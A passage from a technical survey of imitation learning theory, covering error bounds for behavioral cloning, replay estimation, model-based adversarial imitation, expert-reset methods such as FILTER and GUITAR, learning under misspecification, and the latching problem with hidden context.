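Cloning fails differently, on states missing from the recordings. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) worked out how much this reduces performance in tabular tasks, which have a finite number |S| of states. In their setting, the learner may need to take a different action in the same state at each step.

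Suppose the driver reaches some state at step t with probability q. All N recordings miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. Since q(1 − q)^N is never larger than about 0.37/N, the chance that the driver is in an unrecorded state at step t is at most 0.37|S|/N, and the chance that this happens at least once during the trip is at most 0.37|S|T/N. The learner has to guess in such a state, and a wrong guess can add up to T to the gap. Cloning's gap is therefore at most of order |S|T²/N. It falls like 1/N instead of 1/√N because a driver who always acts the same way in a state reveals his action the first time he visits it.

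No method that uses only recorded demonstrations has a better worst case than cloning. In the hard task that Rajaraman and colleagues construct, each ordinary state has one good action, which leads to another ordinary state at random, and every other action leads to a dead end for the rest of the episode. They prove that the same lower bound applies to a learner that acts for N episodes and can ask the expert what to do in every state it reaches, because asking doesn't help in states it never reached. On some tabular tasks, DAgger therefore cannot beat cloning, although it can when mistakes are recoverable.

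A simulator helps a learner that matches reward moments, because the learner can find out which actions lead from an unrecorded state back to recorded ones. But the averages it matches are noisy. With |S| states, the total variation distance between the recorded and true distributions at one step is of order √(|S|/N), so the gap is at most of order T√(|S|/N). The shortcut example shows that the dependence on T and N cannot be improved for a learner that matches the raw averages.

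A third method combines the two. Rajaraman and colleagues call its tabular form Mimic-MD, and Swamy and colleagues call the general form replay estimation. The method's gap is at most of order |S|T^1.5/N or T√(|S|/N), whichever is smaller. The next table shows how the three rates scale for T = 100, leaving out constants and the number of states.

| Method | Rate | N = 100 | N = 400 | N = 10,000 |
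|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | T²/N | 100 | 25 | 1 |
| Matching recorded reward moments | T/√N | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Replay estimation | min(T^1.5/N, T/√N) | 10 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

By these rates, cloning performs as well as moment matching only when N reaches T², while replay estimation outperforms moment matching once N exceeds T. Training with both cloning and moment matching and keeping the better policy cannot replace replay estimation. If a coin toss decides whether the learner faces the task that is hard for cloning or the one that is hard for moment matching, the better of the two policies still has a larger gap than necessary.

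*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that T^1.5/N is the best possible rate for a learner that knows the environment, once there are at least three states. If the expert is also optimal for the true reward, and the reward comes only at the last step, one of the paper's algorithms improves the gap to order 1/N on every task with three states. Assuming an optimal expert does not help a learner that does not know the environment.

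### Replay estimation

In the shortcut example, the learner already knows what the driver does on the side street. The only noise is in what happens to the car afterward, and a simulator can produce as many samples of that as the engineer wants. Replay estimation starts many simulated trips, takes the driver's recorded action in every state that has one, and stops when the car reaches a state that has none. With 10,000 simulated trips, the estimated share in the jam would typically be within half a percentage point of 50 percent, and the learner would no longer have a reason to prefer the shortcut.

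Outside tabular tasks, the learner seldom sees exactly the same state twice, so it has to judge whether it knows the driver's action. Swamy and colleagues use a membership oracle M(s, t) for this. It returns a number near 1 if the cloned policy probably agrees with the expert in state s at step t, and near 0 if it probably does not. The procedure has these steps:

1. Split the recordings into two parts, D1 and D2.
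2. Train a cloned policy and the membership oracle on D1.
3. Run the cloned policy in the simulator many times.
4. Give each step of every trip a prefix weight, P_t = M(s_1, 1) × … × M(s_t, t).
5. Estimate the driver's moments by combining the simulated trips with the recordings in D2.
6. Train a new policy to match these estimates, using any moment-matching algorithm.

The combined estimate for a test function f is

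Ê(f) = average over simulated trips of Σ P_t f(s_t, a_t) + average over D2 of Σ (1 − P_t) f(s_t, a_t)

If both averages were over the driver's own trips, the weights would cancel and leave the ordinary moment. The formula instead takes the first average over the clone's simulated trips, because the clone behaves like the driver where the weight is high. Where the weight is low, the formula uses the driver's own trips.

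The weight at each step has to account for the whole trip so far. Suppose the oracle returns 1, 1, 0.2 and 1 at the first four steps. The fourth state is familiar, but the clone may have reached it after a mistake at the third step, and may visit it more or less often than the driver does. The prefix weights are therefore 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2. The split into D1 and D2 also matters, because if the oracle recognized every state in the recordings it was later applied to, all their prefix weights would be 1 and the second average would be empty.

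The rate comes from a smaller standard error. The recorded trips now matter only after the car has left familiar states, which happens on at most a fraction of order T/N of trips, or 0.25 when T = 100 and N = 400. A quantity that is zero on all other trips has a standard error of about √(0.25/400) = 0.025 instead of √(1/400) = 0.05. Multiplying by the 100 steps gives a total error of about 2.5 instead of 5.

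Swamy and colleagues prove a more general version for policies with adjustable parameters. The gap of replay estimation is at most on the order of the matching bound times √(cloning bound / T). With the numbers above, that is 5 × √(25/100) = 2.5 again. For this version to hold, the learner must recover the parameters of the expert's policy nearly as accurately as its actions, which can be impossible if the recordings cover only a few kinds of states. There also must not be too many states where the clone's top choices are nearly tied.

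The engineer has to build the oracle without knowing the expert's actions in new states. Of the several methods Swamy and colleagues tested, the best was to train a few clones from different starting weights and measure their largest disagreement about the action. A large disagreement gives a low value of M. The prefix weights from this method correlated best with those from an idealized oracle that knew the expert's true actions.

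The experiments used simulated walking robots, with about 1,000 steps per episode, at most 20 demonstrations and 100 replays by the clone. With 12 demonstrations, replay estimation came close to the expert's performance with every oracle, while ordinary moment matching made little progress. The moment-matching baseline was already much better than the original GAIL. Replay estimation did better than cloning when the robot's starting velocity was slightly disturbed. On a version of the walking task with random disturbances, its advantage over moment matching was smaller than first published after bug fixes and baseline tuning raised the baseline's score and lowered replay estimation's, but the difference remained significant.

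The tabular rates do not explain these results. With 12 demonstrations and 1,000 steps, N is far below T, so the two methods have the same worst-case rate. The first environment was also nearly deterministic, so the simulator had little randomness to average out. Swamy and colleagues suspect that random starting positions were enough for the replays to help.

### Counting errors by trip instead of by step

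Simulators and expert queries take a lot of resources, and the usual argument for them is that the number of demonstrations needed for cloning grows as T². But Foster and colleagues show that it grows only linearly with T when the expert is deterministic and the policy uses the same parameters at every step.

Their proof counts trips. Let ρ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the driver at least once during a trip. If they never disagree, they take the same trip and earn the same reward, so

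J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ R · ρ

where R is the largest possible total reward. It doesn't matter whether the driver or the learner is at the wheel when ρ is measured. Until the first disagreement they have taken the same actions, so the chance of a disagreement is the same on the driver's trips as on the learner's. The change from the driver's states to the learner's states, which causes compounding errors in the older analysis, costs nothing here.

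The recordings directly bound ρ, the share of trips on which a policy disagrees with the driver at least once. Suppose the engineer chooses among |Π| deterministic policies, including the driver's, and keeps one that agrees with every recorded action. A policy with a given ρ matches all N recordings with probability (1 − ρ)^N, which is at most e^(−ρN). With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that matches all the recordings has ρ at most log(|Π|/δ)/N.

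For a million policies, 400 recordings and δ = 0.05, this limit is 4.2 percent of trips. If T = R = 100, the gap is at most 4.2, or 8.4 if the trip is twice as long. The older analysis would treat the same 4.2 percent as a limit on the share of steps with an error, then multiply it by T², which gives a useless bound of 420. That analysis ignores the fact that all the errors fall in a small share of the trips.

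The T² bound for a given error per step is still correct. In the UNICYCLE task, a learner that errs with probability 0.01 per step makes at least one error on 63 percent of 100-step trips. Its gap of 37 is consistent with R · ρ = 63. If its error per step stays at 0.01, it will still do worse on longer tasks. Foster and colleagues instead ask how small the error becomes with N recordings, and a longer recording gives more chances to detect that a shared policy is wrong.

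Foster and colleagues prove that log-loss cloning, which maximizes the probability of the recorded actions instead of counting disagreements, has a gap of at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / N

which is 35 in the example. The constant is worse, but the result covers policies that assign probabilities to actions, and it tolerates imperfect training. If the log loss per trip is within e of the minimum, the bound grows only by a term of order Re. An error of e per step in the simple count can cost RTe. Part of this difference comes from the units, though, because the first e is a total over the trip and the second is an average over its steps.

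### Which policies share parameters

The tabular rate of T²/N also remains correct. It has an extra factor of T because the learner in that analysis needs a separate policy for every step. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 3^10 policies that ignore the step number, so log|Π| is about 11. If the policy can change at each of 100 steps, log|Π| is about 1,100.

The next table gives the order of the gap for log-loss cloning, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. C is log|Π|, and C₁ is the same quantity for the policy at a single step.

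| Expert and policy class | Total reward at most R | Reward up to 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, shared parameters | RC/N | TC/N |
| Deterministic, separate policy for each step | RTC₁/N | T²C₁/N |
| Random, shared parameters, worst case | R√(C/N) | T√(C/N) |
| Random, shared parameters, variance σ² | √(σ²C/N) + RC/N | √(σ²C/N) + TC/N |
| Random, shared parameters, recoverable | No separate result | H√(TC/N) + TC/N |

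If a robot earns 1 for finishing a task and nothing otherwise, R is 1 and the first entry does not depend on T. A task with a reward at every step has R = T.

The variance σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the total reward. It is zero for a deterministic expert. When it is large, the gap falls only like 1/√N, and the number of demonstrations needed to reduce the gap to a fixed size grows like T². Rajaraman and colleagues found a rate close to 1/N for stochastic experts in tabular tasks, but that rate holds on average over possible sets of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues show that no method can guarantee it on a single set, even with some constant probability.

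Every row of the table assumes that the policy class contains the expert (realizability). If the best available policy errs on a share ε of steps, cloning by counting errors can have an extra gap of order T²ε. The table is also of little use for deterministic policies with continuous actions. For these policies, ρ can be 1, so the trip-level bound is consistent with the exponential growth of errors described earlier.

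### What expert queries can still add

Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the expert cannot improve the linear rate in general. They construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which a mistake lowers the total reward by at most 1 if the expert then takes over. Every method still has a gap of order T/N or more on some version of this task, even when the environment is known and the method can query the expert in the states it reaches.

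Expert queries can help if each step has its own policy. A log-loss version of DAgger then has a gap of order HTC₁/N, compared with T²C₁/N for cloning. With shared parameters, its bound is HTC/N, which is no better than cloning's TC/N unless H is well below 1. Most practical systems share parameters across steps, so a long task alone does not justify expert queries for them.

There are other reasons to query the expert, and Foster and colleagues construct an example for each. In one, the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, but the second action can repair any first action and is easy to learn. DAgger needs only a few episodes because it can ignore the first rule and learn the repair. A learner that has only recordings must imitate the complicated rule, which can take arbitrarily many demonstrations. In another, the learner faces one of two experts and could tell which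 by querying it in a particular state, but neither expert ever goes there. A learner that deliberately visits that state and queries the expert there can identify it almost at once. DAgger doesn't explore on purpose, so it gains nothing in this example.

Foster and colleagues call these constructions somewhat contrived. They also note that many experiments have found benefits from expert queries but usually didn't separate the effect of the queries from that of the loss function.

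In their own experiments, they trained clones on episodes of different lengths to test how cloning depends on the length of the task. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed about the same.

| Task | What the learner does | Effect of a longer episode on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Makes a simulated figure walk | Almost none |
| Beamrider | Plays an Atari game from images | Slightly smaller |
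| Car | Steers around obstacles | Slightly larger |
| Dyck | Closes a sequence of brackets in the right order | Clearly larger |

On the first two tasks, episodes ranged from 50 to 500 steps. A longer episode of Beamrider contains more states and actions to learn from, which may explain the improvement.

In the Dyck bracket task, a small GPT-2-style language model learned from sequences that another such model had written. The task gets harder as the sequences get longer, so it needs a larger policy class. Foster and colleagues roughly measured this growth by multiplying the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices. The product increased with sequence length. It grew much less for the car task, where the gap also grew less. So sharing parameters does not make cloning independent of T if a longer task requires a more complicated policy.

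In all four tasks the clone had the same architecture as the expert network, which ensured realizability, but realizability isn't guaranteed when the expert is a human driver. The experiments also give little evidence that training with the log loss produces better clones, since a squared-error loss did about as well on Walker2d and the car task. The log loss was more useful than squared error for monitoring training. In one Walker2d run, the log loss on held-out recordings closely tracked the clone's reward, whereas under squared-error training some policies with nearly the same held-out loss earned quite different rewards.

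### Separating the reward from the environment

Adversarial imitation can still need fewer demonstrations than cloning when the reward is simpler than the policy. A rule for good driving may depend on ten features while the policy that satisfies it is a large network. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, make this precise with an algorithm called MB-AIL. It uses the demonstrations to learn the reward and its own driving to learn the environment. Each round has three parts:

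1. Drive with the current policy and add the trip to the data.
2. Update the reward with a no-regret algorithm, so that it favors the expert's trips over the learner's.
3. Keep every model of the environment that explains the data nearly as well as the best one. Among these models and all policies, pick the pair that promises the highest total reward.

The third part makes the learner explore, because an uncertain route looks good until the data rule it out.

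Suppose the total reward is at most 1 and the target for the imitation gap is Δ. The leading terms in the sample sizes, ignoring constants and logarithms, are then

demonstrations: σ_E² log|𝓡| / Δ²

episodes of driving: σ² d log|𝓟| / Δ²

Here 𝓡 is the class of rewards, 𝓟 is the class of environment models, and d measures how hard the environment is to explore. σ_E² is the variance of the total reward under the expert's policy, and σ² is the variance under the relevant policies during learning. Neither formula contains T. If σ_E² = 0.25, log|𝓡| = 5 and Δ = 0.05, the first formula gives 500 demonstrations. Cloning has the same formula with log|Π| in place of log|𝓡|, so with the same σ_E² and Δ, a policy class with log|Π| = 50 would need 5,000 demonstrations.

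The comparison depends on where the randomness comes from. The variance for cloning includes only the effect of the expert's own choices, while the variance for MB-AIL also includes randomness in the environment, such as whether the signs lead to a highway or a jam. If the driver always acts the same way in a random environment, as in the shortcut example, the cloning variance is zero and cloning needs a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/Δ, but the guarantee for MB-AIL still has a term in 1/Δ².

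Li and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the factor σ_E²/Δ² in general, which leaves only the factor log|𝓡| unexplained. Their lower bound for driving contains a factor e^(−N), so it shows that MB-AIL is nearly optimal when demonstrations are scarce, but not when they are plentiful. In their experiments, a practical version of the algorithm needed no more samples than existing methods.

Replay estimation assumes a simulator that the engineer can run without limit. Without one, learning the environment can take a great deal of driving. MB-TAIL, a 2023 method for tabular tasks with a deterministic expert, reaches the rate |S|T^1.5/N without a simulator. When the reward is at most 1 per step, it needs on the order of T³|S|²|A|/Δ² episodes of interaction with the environment. Ignoring constant factors, that is 3 million episodes for 100 steps (T), 10 states (|S|), 3 actions (|A|) and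 a gap (Δ) of 10.

### Starting from a cloned policy and a cloned reward

Orsini and colleagues found that starting adversarial training from a cloned policy usually helped very little, even though cloning already learns so much from the demonstrations. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the initial reward function.

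They bound the gap after K rounds by a sum of several terms. One depends on how far the starting policy is from the expert's, and cloning reduces it. Another is the reward error,

(1/K) × (gap of the starting policy under the true reward − its gap under the starting reward)

A random starting reward may rank the cloned policy and the expert quite differently from the true reward, in which case the first updates push the policy in a wrong direction. The resulting error term shrinks as K grows, so it matters most early in training. It also matters less if the clone is very good, because the gap between the clone and the expert is then small under any reward. A separate statistical term, of order T√(|S||A|/N), depends on the number of demonstrations N, not on K.

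The remedy of Xu and colleagues, CoPT-AIL, gets both starting points from a single cloning run. It uses the logarithm of the cloned policy's action probability as the first reward. Suppose the expert maximizes the true reward plus an entropy bonus of strength 1, and let V(s) be the best achievable value of that sum from state s. Then

log π_E(a|s) = r(s, a) − V(s) + 𝔼[ V(next state) ]

where V is zero after the last step. Over a whole trip the V terms cancel, as in ValueDICE, and only the true total minus V at the start remains. Two policies start from the same distribution of states, so the difference between their totals is the same under log π_E as under the true reward.

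In the earlier example of the tree, the driver goes left in 80 percent of trips, so the log-probabilities are −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. Their difference, 1.39, is the weight that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds.

Xu and colleagues prove that the better starting reward improves the bound under additional assumptions. Their method also outperformed earlier adversarial methods in their experiments. The argument is weakest for a driver who always makes the same choice, because every other action then has a log-probability of minus infinity. The clone's probabilities are also unreliable in states that the recordings do not cover, where a starting reward would be most useful.

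### A faster rate for a different gap

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published an error bound that shrinks like 1/N with N demonstrations and like 1/K with K episodes of driving. It holds even for random experts, for whom the other general results require a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/Δ². But it covers only the regularized gap, the gap in their game with penalties on the reward and the policy.

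| Method | Expert | What the bound covers | Demonstrations | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss cloning | Deterministic | Imitation gap | 1/Δ | None |
| Log-loss cloning | Random | Imitation gap | 1/Δ² | None |
| MB-TAIL | Deterministic | Imitation gap | 1/Δ | 1/Δ² |
| MB-AIL | Random | Imitation gap | 1/Δ² | 1/Δ² |
| Dually Regularized AIL (Zhou and colleagues) | Random | Regularized gap | 1/Δ | 1/Δ |

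A small example shows how the regularized gap can fall faster. Let the test function be w when the car passes the tree on the left and −w when it passes on the right. Suppose the driver's and learner's averages differ by d when w = 1. Without a penalty, and with w between −1 and 1, the worst-case gap is d. With a penalty of αw²/2, and leaving out the penalty on the policy, it becomes

max over w of [ wd − αw²/2 ] = d²/(2α)

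If sampling noise makes d about 1/√N, then d² is about 1/N. For α = 1, going from 400 to 40,000 demonstrations reduces the regularized gap by a factor of 100, from 0.00125 to 0.0000125, but reduces the mismatch d only by a factor of 10, from 0.05 to 0.005. If the true reward has w = 1, the imitation gap is d, so in this example it still falls like 1/√N.

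## The cost of policy search, and experts the learner cannot copy

Reward moments have the tightest bound on the imitation gap, but the learner may have to search much longer for a policy that matches them. Swamy and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a task called TREE, in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state and the expert always takes the rightmost branch. With two actions at each of 30 steps, there are 2^30 sequences, or about a billion. A reward-matching learner has to choose among whole sequences, because each action determines which states it can reach later.

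A learner that matches values starts from given states instead. These are the expert's states with off-policy moments, and can be states from the learner's earlier rounds with on-policy moments. The learner only has to choose between two actions in each of the 30 states, for a total of 60 options.

### An exponential lower bound

In 2023, Swamy and colleagues used the same kind of tree to prove a lower bound for standard inverse reinforcement learning. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single endpoint of the tree and 0 everywhere else, and the true reward is 1 at the expert's endpoint. With |A| actions, both the primal and the dual scheme can need on the order of |A|^T interactions with the environment to come within half of the best possible reward. In the dual scheme, the learner has to search the tree again for each new reward, because only one path leads to a reward. The primal scheme averages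 all past rewards, but the learner still has to search because some endpoints may have a higher average reward than others.

This tree is easy for behavioral cloning. The expert and the environment are deterministic, so one recording contains the right action at every step. The standard schemes take so long because they use the recordings only to choose the reward, not to search for a policy.

### Starting from the expert's states

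Swamy and colleagues give two methods that address this problem by starting the learner in states from the demonstrations. These states work like waypoints along the shortest path through a maze.

MMDP (moment matching by dynamic programming) trains a separate policy for each step, beginning with the last. For step t, it works as follows:

1. Put the learner in a state that the expert visited at step t, and let it take a random action. Let the policies already trained for the later steps finish the trip. Repeat this many times.
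2. Use these trips to estimate how much of each candidate reward follows each action.
3. Pick the policy for step t that has the smallest worst-case shortfall against the expert's action.

Like off-policy value matching, MMDP compares actions in the expert's states. But the simulator shows what follows each action, so the engineer only has to specify a class of rewards, not a class of action-values.

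Up to constants and a factor logarithmic in the sizes of the policy and reward classes, MMDP needs at most T³|A|²/ε² interactions for each of the T steps. For two actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 320 million interactions in total at 30 steps and 5 billion at 60. With the omitted factors included, the guarantee at 30 steps may be no better than trying all of the roughly one billion action sequences. At 60 steps there are about a billion billion sequences, so the guarantee is far better than trying them all.

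NRMM (no-regret moment matching) trains one policy for all steps, which is more practical for long tasks. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick a random step t, put the learner in a state the expert visited at that step, and let it take a random action. Let the current policy finish the trip. Repeat this many times.
2. Find the reward on which the current policy's complete trips fall furthest below the expert's.
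3. Label each random action with the total of this reward from that point to the end.
4. Retrain the policy on the data from all rounds, so that it prefers actions with high labels.

A round takes no more work than one step of MMDP, but the number of rounds depends on the task. In the second step, NRMM compares complete trips because comparisons of partial trips are noisier. If the rewards at different steps are independent with variance σ², a comparison of complete trips has variance 2Tσ², while one based on partial trips has variance T(T − 1)σ². For T = 100, the variances are 200σ² and 9,900σ².

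Both methods have a quadratic bound on the imitation gap, εT², instead of a linear one. As with off-policy value moments, the CLIFF task shows that this bound cannot be improved in general, because a mistake at the first step counts in only one of the T starting positions.

Both methods also have dual versions, which search for a policy after fixing the reward. A search that starts from the expert's states can miss the best policy for that reward if that policy visits quite different states. In an early draft, Swamy and colleagues concluded that the dual versions therefore didn't work. They later proved that the learner only has to do as well as the expert in each round, even if a better policy exists.

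### An advantage over cloning

Cloning also has a quadratic bound and needs no simulator. But MMDP can take the learner's later mistakes into account, as Swamy and colleagues show with a task called DANTE. The task has three rows, and at each step the learner can move up, move down or stay. The expert always stays in the center row. The learner gets a reward of 1 for each step in the top two rows.

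Suppose T = 100, and the learner's policy for step 2 moves down with probability 0.1, while its policies for all later steps stay in their row. At step 1, cloning copies the expert and stays in the center. The learner then drops to the bottom row on a tenth of its trips and loses 99 steps of reward each time, so the gap is 9.9. MMDP can learn from these losses in its practice trips to move up at step 1. A move down at step 2 then only returns the learner to the center row, and the gap is zero.

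However, this works only if the reward class is one-sided. If the class also contains the opposite reward, −1 for each step in the top two rows, then moving up at step 1 scores 9.9 below the expert's action under that reward, while staying in the center has no shortfall under either. MMDP would then copy the expert, just as cloning does. Its dual version avoids this problem because it chooses the reward by comparing complete trips. A learner that moves up spends as many steps in the top two rows as the expert, so the two score the same under either reward.

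### FILTER

FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets) starts the learner in an expert state with probability α and from the normal start otherwise. It is NRMM when α = 1 and close to standard inverse reinforcement learning when α = 0. The gap is at most the smaller of εT² and ε′T, where ε is the training error from expert states and ε′ is the error from the normal start. Swamy and colleagues could not prove much more, because a small error on the mixture doesn't guarantee a usefully small error on either part.

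Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on three walking robots in PyBullet and on two large AntMaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. On the walking tasks, the learners received 25 demonstrations. Cloning would have matched the expert under these conditions, so the researchers made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. The baseline was an improved version of GAIL that used an integral probability metric.

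FILTER found good policies much faster than the baseline on four of the five tasks. For the walking robots, α = 0.5 worked better than α = 1, perhaps because they also have to learn to accelerate from a standstill before they can match the expert's gait. α = 1 worked best in the mazes, and Swamy and colleagues recommend a higher α when exploration is harder.

The maze results depend on more than the starting states. Training began with a short period of cloning, and half of the policy updates used batches of demonstrations, including the expert's actions. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that FILTER earned no reward in the same mazes when its updates did not include the demonstrations.

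### Hybrid inverse reinforcement learning

Simulators can usually start a robot in any state, but this is seldom possible in a real kitchen or on a real road. Ren and colleagues therefore looked for other ways to focus the search on the expert's behavior.

They start from the same observation as the proof for the dual versions, that the learner doesn't have to find the best policy for each reward. Suppose a tree has four endpoints, and each candidate reward gives 1 at the expert's endpoint, 2 at one of the others, and 0 at the remaining two. If the learner goes to the endpoint worth 2, the second player can switch to a reward that puts the 2 elsewhere, and the expert then scores 1 more than the learner. A learner that maximizes each reward has to search the tree again after every switch, but one that only has to match the expert can go to the expert's endpoint and stay there.

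Ren and colleagues prove that this weaker goal is enough, even if the learner reaches it only on average. Let f_k be the reward in round k and π_k the policy. For a mixture of the policies from K rounds,

J(π_E) − J(mixture) ≤ (1/K) Σ [ J(π_E, f_k) − J(π_k, f_k) ] + T · (average regret of the reward player)

Any policy search that keeps the first term small works. Ren and colleagues use hybrid reinforcement learning, which trains on a mix of the learner's own trips and recorded ones. SQIL and AdRIL had already mixed data this way, but without an analysis of how the mixing affects the guarantee.

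The paper proposes two algorithms, HyPE and HyPER. HyPE trains an action-value network and a policy on the mixed data. HyPER learns a model of the environment from the mixed data, then trains the policy inside the model, where it can start from any expert state. HyPER interacts with the real environment only to collect data for the model and the reward.

| Method | Starts in expert states | Upper bound on the gap |
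|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | No | εT, but the search can take \|A\|^T interactions |
| MMDP, NRMM | Yes | εT² |
| FILTER | Sometimes | The smaller of εT² and ε′T |
| HyPE | No | Order T²/√M for M policy updates per round, plus the reward player's error |
| HyPER | Only in the learned model | (ε + 2√ε_M)T², where ε_M is the model's error, plus the reward player's error |

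HyPE needs on the order of T² updates per round, or 10,000 for T = 100, to bring the first term of its bound down to order T. The bound also requires strong assumptions about the environment and the class of action-values.

On four walking tasks with 64 demonstrations and occasional random actions, HyPE and HyPER approached the expert's performance much faster than FILTER, cloning and the improved GAIL, with a larger lead on the harder tasks. HyPER trained for only 150,000 real steps, while the methods without a model trained for a million. Ren and colleagues suspect their methods did better than FILTER because they use the expert's actions as well as its states.

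In the large mazes, HyPE made some progress but did worse than cloning. It overtook cloning when it could also start from expert states. HyPER overtook cloning without starting from expert states in the real environment, and it reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE needed when starting from those states. However, HyPER needs enough data to learn a good model. In the mazes it needed about 80,000 recorded steps, because smaller samples left parts of the maze almost uncovered. With only five demonstrations on the walking tasks, HyPER did rather poorly, while HyPE still learned faster than the other reward-matching methods.

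### When the policy class does not contain the expert

These guarantees, like the fast rates for log-loss cloning, assume that the learner can act exactly as the expert does. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. For example, a human driver can read a police officer's hand signals at an intersection, while a car's cameras and software may miss them. A robot can have worn joints or different limbs from its teacher. More data and computation do not remove the resulting error.

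With unlimited computation, the learner could still find a good policy. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe an algorithm, STILE, that assumes the learner already knows the environment. For each pair of policies, it finds the test function that best separates them. It then picks the policy whose worst mismatch with the demonstrations across these functions is smallest. The resulting gap grows only linearly with the length of the task. But a class of a million policies contains about 500 billion pairs, and comparing every pair is infeasible for neural networks.

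Without further assumptions, no efficient method exists. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound by Jia and colleagues for tasks with as many as 2^T policies, none of which is the expert's. To come within ¼ of the best result, any algorithm must query the expert or the simulator about as many times as there are policies. This holds even if the expert answers with exact action-values, so the bound also applies to DAgger.

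### Measuring how much the learner can improve

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues add an assumption called reward-agnostic policy completeness. Take the learner's current policy π and a candidate reward r, and consider two ways to improve π in the expert's states. One picks the best action separately in every state. The other has to use a single policy π′ from the learner's class Π. The completeness error c is the largest possible difference between the two improvements:

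c = max over π in Π and r of ( 𝔼_{π_E}[ max over a of A_r^π(s, a) ] − max over π′ in Π of 𝔼_{π_E}[ A_r^π(s, π′) ] )

Suppose a police officer waves the car through an intersection half the time and tells it to stop the other half. The car can't see the signals, and its current policy is to wait. Driving on has a reward of 1 if the officer is waving the car through and −5 otherwise, while waiting has a reward of 0. A driver who sees the signals can average ½ × 1 = 0.5 by driving on only when it is allowed. A policy that doesn't use the signals averages −2 if it always drives on, so the best it can do is wait, which earns 0.5 less than the driver. If one in 20 of the driver's states is such an intersection and the car can act correctly everywhere else, the average difference for this reward is 0.025.

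GUITAR (Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Resets) alternates between a no-regret update of the reward and a backward policy search like that of MMDP. If it starts from the expert's states, the average gap of its policies over K rounds is at most

cT + εT² + T√(log|𝓡| / K)

for a class 𝓡 of rewards between 0 and 1. The first term is the cost of not being able to copy the expert. With c = 0.025 and T = 100 it is 2.5, which is what the car loses by waiting at five intersections. A more accurate search reduces the second term, and an error of ε = 1/T makes it linear in T.

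The first term is linear in T only if c doesn't grow with T, but c can be as large as T. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also note that their condition does not capture whether any policy can recover from a mistake, for example in a task with a cliff. They leave open whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure when the learner cannot act like the expert.

### Where to start the learner

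If a learner cannot copy the expert, practice that starts from the expert's states may be wasted. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get there. A robot with no sense of touch might move a peg close to a hole, as the expert does, and then fail to insert it.

The best policy in the learner's own class would provide better starting states, but nobody knows that policy in advance. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest using recordings from other policies the learner can carry out, such as mediocre demonstrations by the same model of robot. GUITAR takes only starting states from these recordings, and the reward still comes from a comparison with the expert.

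How much these recordings help depends on their coverage. Let C_B be the largest ratio between how often the best policy in the class visits a state and how often the recordings do. If the best policy spends 10 percent of its time in a state and the recordings only 2 percent, C_B is at least 5. For N expert steps, M other steps and a constant L that depends on the policy and reward classes, the bounds improve if

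C_B · (1 + √(L/(N + M))) < 1 + √(L/N)

With L = 20, N = 100 and M = 10,000, C_B has to be below about 1.39. This limit approaches 1 as the number of expert steps grows, so under the formula, the extra recordings mostly make up for scarce demonstrations.

The experiments concern a different benefit, that of starting in states the learner can reach. In one maze, a barrier blocked the expert's route, so the robot had to take another. Among the methods that interacted with the environment, only GUITAR solved this task. The second player received only the robot's horizontal position, so it could not penalize the robot for taking a different route. In another maze, each trip ended after 50 steps, before the learner could reach the second half. GUITAR learned faster than FILTER there.

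In a third test, the learner had a different body from the expert. For the four-legged robot, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues made the leg segments 38 percent larger and shifted the range of the joints. FILTER could not run because the new body could not take the expert's exact positions. GUITAR learned faster than standard inverse reinforcement learning, and cloning did badly.

In these three tests, the extra recordings came from the best policy the learner could carry out. This is a favorable case, since an engineer who had such a policy would already have solved the task.

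The starting states don't have to cover every state the best policy visits. On the large AntMaze tasks, using only recordings of fewer than 500 steps worked about as well as using the full dataset, while using only the longer recordings failed.

### Experts who know something the learner cannot see

A learner that lacks some of the expert's information can sometimes infer it during an episode. For example, a self-driving car can infer how slippery the road is from how the car responds. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study tasks in which the hidden information, called the context, stays the same for the whole episode and the learner sees the full history of states and actions.

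Engineers often give a policy its recent history for this purpose, but a cloned policy may then repeat its last action. Researchers have seen this with steering, braking and acceleration. Swamy and colleagues call it latching and explain it with a small guessing game.

One of five levers is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and pulls it 90 percent of the time, otherwise choosing at random among the other four. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the lever was correct, but the signal is wrong 20 percent of the time. The learner starts without any information. Suppose it pulls a wrong lever and gets a negative signal.

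A negative signal is four times as likely after pulling a wrong lever as after pulling the correct one, so it should reduce the odds that the pulled lever is correct by a factor of 4. But the cloned policy learned from histories in which the expert chose every action. The expert pulls a lever with probability 0.9 if it is correct and 0.025 if another lever is correct, so each pull in those histories raises the odds for that lever by a factor of 36. The cloned policy treats its own pulls as the same kind of evidence. When it pulls a wrong lever and gets a negative signal, its odds for that lever therefore rise by a factor of 36/4 = 9. It pulls the lever again, which raises the odds further, and it never switches to another lever.

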